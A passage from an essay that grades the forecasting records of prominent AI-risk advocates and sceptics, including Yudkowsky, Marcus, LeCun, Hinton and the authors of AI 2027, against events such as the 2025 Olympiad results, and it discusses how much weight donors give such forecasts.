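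The reply to this objection was that an original thinker can still be an unreliable forecaster. Yudkowsky is worth reading for anyone deciding which ideas deserve study, but his originality doesn't help someone who has to divide a budget and needs to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%.

The two sides agreed that Yudkowsky's probabilities are too high, and they tried to work out how much this matters to a donor. The researcher imagined a project that is valuable only if certain claims of Yudkowsky's are true. Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance and everyone else gives them 10%. A donor might halve his figure to correct for overconfidence and then give it 30% of the weight:

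0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205.

The project then looks about twice as valuable as it would to a donor who ignored him. The researcher considers a factor of two small compared with the other uncertainties in such grants.

Another commenter answered with a case where the difference is much larger. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic is worthwhile only if AI doesn't kill everyone first. Such work matters in half of possible futures if doom from AI is 50% likely, but in only one in 10,000 if doom is 99.99% likely, which is roughly what the commenter took Yudkowsky to believe.

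The gap of 5,000 times requires complete deference, though. Giving Yudkowsky's unadjusted figure 30% of the weight, and 50% the rest, leaves a survival probability of

0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.35.

The value of the pandemic work falls by less than a third. Yudkowsky's extreme number is therefore dangerous mainly to people who adopt it outright. Garfinkel was worried about those people, especially newcomers who don't know how widely views differ.

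### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky's best result comes from an exchange in late 2021 with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects smoother progress and a lower risk than he does. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, because he thought a better understanding of AI should also produce better short-term forecasts. Yudkowsky answered that they would both extend the same trends until the world suddenly changed, so they might not disagree about the next few years.

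Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one disagreement, over whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave this at least a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it less than 8%. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which began the following year, answered a similar question. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard.

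| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 16% or more | 0.71 | 1.83 |
| Tournament's specialists | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.45 |
| Christiano | less than 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 |
| Tournament's superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.77 |

Lower scores are better, and the table uses exactly 16% and 8% for the two men. All four forecasters thought the event unlikely, so the better scores went to those who were less wrong. The result favours Yudkowsky's general view over Christiano's by at least 0.16/0.08, or 2 to 1. A related forecast is less clear. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at an Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved the hardest problem of the 2024 contest, but it took days, while contestants have hours. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that every model at the 2025 contest failed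 problem 6, which is usually the hardest. Christiano's doubt was therefore justified only if the contest's time limits apply.

Yudkowsky also has a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on whether AI will end the world by 2030. Because nobody could collect after an extinction, Caplan paid $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if it hasn't. The bet is very weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believes, because the chance of doom at which he would break even on average depends on what he could earn on the money. Ignoring investment returns, that chance is 50%. If he invested the $100 at 5% above inflation, it would grow to about $189 in thirteen years, and the chance would be only about 6%.

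### Marcus on the limits of deep learning

Marcus made his best-known claim about deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). The article is more cautious than its title, saying that "we may already be running into scaling limits" because models larger than GPT-3 were improving little on truthfulness, reasoning, common sense and avoiding toxic language. Marcus wanted developers to combine neural networks with older programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. He cited as evidence a 2021 contest at the computer game NetHack that a rule-based program won by a wide margin.

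The title was wrong as a forecast that progress was about to stall. Marcus mocked GPT-3 for predicting death after a glass of cranberry and grape juice. Three years later, models were solving Olympiad problems, so reasoning, one of the four weaknesses he had identified, had improved a great deal. But language models still invent facts, as he predicted.

Marcus has since told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. That claim is much easier to defend than his other suggestion, that the limits might already be close. He hedged both with words such as "may" and "perhaps", so it is impossible to score him on either.

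Marcus deserves credit for a narrower point he made in 2022, that the "scaling laws", which relate a model's size and data to its performance, were observations that might not hold forever. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects rapid progress, guesses that no leading company did a substantially larger training run in the year after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, though it is very unsure. If so, much of the later progress came from other improvements. Most of those still involve training neural networks, so they don't show that Marcus was right about symbols.

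### Marcus's yearly predictions

Marcus also makes predictions each year and reviews them afterwards, which few advocates do. In *Review of past predictions*, he judged that all seven of his main predictions for 2024 were about right. A critic he asked to assess them gave him 3.25 out of 7.

Much of the gap comes from how the predictions were worded. Marcus predicted that there would be no massive advance, and added in brackets "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5". He counted this as a success because OpenAI released no GPT-5 in 2024. The critic counted it as a failure because OpenAI developed its first reasoning models that year, which work through a problem at length before answering. Marcus called the assessment uncharitable and pointed out that most people had expected GPT-5. He had named a measurable event, as a forecaster should, but the absence of GPT-5 couldn't settle his wider claim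 that there would be no massive advance.

Marcus sorted his 25 predictions for 2025 by confidence, and in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI forecasts every year, checked one of them in *2025 in AI predictions*. Marcus had predicted that no system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, and she agreed that none had. The bet runs until the end of 2027.

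Sixteen out of 17 is less impressive than it looks, because nine of the 17 predictions were that something would "continue", such as hallucinations, copyright lawsuits or weak regulation. Always predicting no change would have got most of these right. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions a year and had 33 clear successes out of 69, or 48%. Its rate may be lower only because it chose harder questions.

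But some of Marcus's rivals did expect things to change. Elon Musk thought AI would probably be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which Taylor rates mostly false. Marcus was right that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would be unreliable in most uses, though coding agents were the main exception. Newport's *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* describes an agent that spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a menu.

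Marcus's worst predictions have been about the valuations of AI companies. In his review of 2024, he admitted being "flat out wrong about investors", who had just valued OpenAI at over $150 billion. He then suggested, with medium confidence, that valuations of major AI companies could start to fall in 2025. OpenAI's reached $500 billion that October. For 2026, he predicted that people would come to see 2025 as the peak of the bubble, but added that valuations might rise first, so it can't yet be proved wrong. He was right that AI would be an issue in the midterm elections.

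### LeCun and the table

LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman in January 2022 that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, and that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. He said a language model would therefore never learn it, even one as advanced as "GPT-5000". Within about a year, chatbots trained on text were correctly answering that the object would move. He had assumed that a model could learn only what text spells out, but it can also infer facts from millions of indirect descriptions.

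In 2023 he offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 1% and n = 500, the chance of a correct answer is about 0.7%. LeCun thought this could not be fixed without a major redesign. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. If the model corrects 99% of its errors, e falls to 0.01% and the chance of a correct answer rises to about 95%. Developers have since trained models to check their own work, and these models write long mathematical proofs while still producing one token at a time.

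LeCun also predicted in 2023 that within five years nobody sensible would use models of this kind. The deadline is 2028, and meeting it would require a very rapid change. His broader doubt that text alone can teach a machine enough about the physical world has held up better. Marcus notes that reviewers were scathing about an early household robot in 2025, but this is only weak support, because robots have other problems besides their understanding of the world.

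### Hinton and the radiologists

Sceptics quote Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiology more than any other. He told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now" because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus quotes this in Nautilus but leaves out what Hinton said next, that it might take ten years.

The ten years have passed too, and hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Some AI systems match or beat doctors at finding particular abnormalities in scans. But radiologists also consult colleagues, examine patients' histories and take responsibility for the diagnosis, so a program can do one part of the job very well without replacing them. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

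The mistake has limited relevance to his warnings about extinction. It shows that he can be certain and wrong about how quickly a technology will change the world. But he made it as an enthusiast for AI, years before he became known for his fears, so it isn't evidence of a bias towards pessimism.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is the alarming forecast that has been scored in the most detail. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published this scenario in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI could automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills humanity.

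Kokotajlo attracted attention with a 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it as almost entirely right, but the blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*. He does acknowledge that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not in 2025 as forecast, and that the expected rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. Marcus, a sceptic, also admits that AI misinformation has done less harm than he feared.

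In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group behind the scenario checked its first year. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation of the leading company reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
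| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The programming result was the worst of these. The best score started at 72% and rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. The group estimated that progress across all the measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

That figure depends on how the group combined the results. It averaged within categories first and then across them. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power and would have dominated a simple average, so the choice is reasonable, and it lowered the authors' score. Changes in their own estimates also complicate the grade. They gave themselves a very low mark for how much AI speeds up research, but AI Futures Project says this was mostly because they had overestimated the speed-up at the starting date.

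In August 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead repeated the exercise in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and put the pace at 70% to 90%. Kokotajlo summarised it as about 75%. But they had dropped some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so part of the rise from 65% may come from scoring different questions. One of the three had earlier written, in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, that revenue was moving further ahead of the scenario.

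Their largest error was expecting AI to become much more important to the public than it has, at least by the survey they chose as a measure, though they now doubt it was a good one. They also wrongly expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing it. Lifland's median for AI that could do all of a company's programming was later, 2030, and he now thinks this looks better than the 2028 date from their statistical model. A slower pace than the scenario's is therefore roughly what he expected.

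A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can yet grade the scenario's claims about whether AI shares human goals, which is the main gap in the exercise. Matthew Barnett, a critic of Yudkowsky's thesis, expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until around 2029, according to Taylor. If Barnett and *AI 2027* predict similar events until then, those events can't show which is right about extinction.

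### Other forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters who are alarmed about AI sometimes underestimate how fast it will progress. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated when AI would transform the world, based on how much computing power it might need. A retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* credits her with forecasting the growth in data centre spending almost correctly. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%, so her dates were too late.

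Forecasters as a group erred in both directions in 2025. Participants in the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expected a score of 88% on the same programming test by the end of the year, but the result was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

Most of the predictions about 2025 that Taylor evaluated overestimated AI. Dario Amodei said in March that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor marks false in the relevant sense. Brundage expected AI capable of causing billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths, but Taylor finds no strong sign that it arrived that year. One of her own predictions underestimated AI because she hadn't expected reasoning models to be as capable as they were. She warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend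 to be those who expect rapid progress, so her sample can't show that AI forecasters in general overestimate its abilities.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and that date hasn't passed yet. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) reports that median expert forecasts moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. The change brings experts closer to Aschenbrenner, but it doesn't show that he is right, because the new forecasts could also be wrong.

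### Near-term accuracy and estimates of extinction

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. Forecasters' accuracy on the questions resolved so far was almost unrelated to their extinction estimates (see the previous section).

The lack of a relationship may partly be noise, because 38 questions on many subjects are a rough measure of skill. Random error in a measure hides part of any real correlation:

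observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy scores × reliability of risk estimates).

If the risk estimates were perfectly reliable but only 20% of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.13, which is easy to miss among 169 people. The tournament is therefore better evidence against a strong relationship than against a weak one.

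In 2023, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss its risks for eight weeks, to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but the best ones they found would have closed only a small part of the gap. They disagreed mostly about what happens after AI becomes very capable, and track records from before then can't settle that.

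The institute asked a panel in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), a repost of the institute's findings, shows that specialists and superforecasters both predicted a larger effect the second time. This doesn't mean that the superforecasters now fear extinction more, because a larger effect could be good or bad.

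### Advocates without a score

Nobody appears to have published a systematic score of the track records of most other advocates in this debate, including Soares, Yampolskiy and Bengio among the alarmed, and Bender, Gebru, Hanna, Andreessen and Sacks among the critics. Yudkowsky and LeCun have no such score either, because the published criticisms of both rely on selected examples.

Some of these people and groups have made few predictions that anyone could score. ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute mostly argue for policies. Andreessen's claim about regulation depends on which rules governments adopt, and nobody can test Yampolskiy's claim about control until much more advanced AI exists.

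Bender has come closer to making a testable claim. In 2020, she and the linguist Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that learns English only by listening in on two people's messages. They argued that the octopus could not help if one of the people was attacked by a bear and asked how to make a weapon from sticks. Chatbots now give usable advice on such questions. Bender maintains that producing suitable text isn't the same as understanding it, a claim that can't be tested by predicting a chatbot's answers.

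The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is sceptical about how quickly AI and robots will spread, has shown that an advocate can keep a proper record. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel. He reviews them every New Year, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. He grades himself, but anyone can check his verdicts because he can't change the original list or leave out the failures.
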